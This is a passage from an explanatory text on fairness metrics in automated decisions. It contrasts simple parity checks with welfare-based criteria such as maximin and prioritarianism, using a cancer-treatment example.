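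These alternatives are harder to use than the four parities. To check FPR parity, an auditor needs four counts, the numbers of wrongly flagged and correctly cleared people in each group. To check maximin, the auditor also needs a utility for each combination of decision and outcome, and must know which other rules the decision maker could have used. Prioritarianism requires a weight for the worst-off group, and sufficientarianism requires a minimum level. Neither comes from the data.

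The result can be very sensitive to the utilities. If the side effects in the cancer example take away 0.5 years instead of 0.8, treatment becomes worthwhile for anyone with more than a 20% chance of avoiding them. The hospital should then treat every patient in both groups, if it has the resources. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that utilities are difficult to define in practice, and they give no general method for defining them.

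Choosing one of the four metrics doesn't avoid this difficulty. A hospital that equalises treatment rates or TPRs assumes that treatment is good for the patients it adds, and it can be wrong about that even if it never estimates the benefit. The corresponding assumption in welfare investigations, that an investigation harms innocent people in every group, is much safer. A rough estimate of the utilities may be enough to tell the two cases apart. If, under every plausible estimate, the decision helps everyone in the comparison or harms everyone, a simple parity metric is a reasonable choice. If it helps some people and harms others depending on their risk, as the cancer drug does, the hospital should first work out whom the treatment would help.
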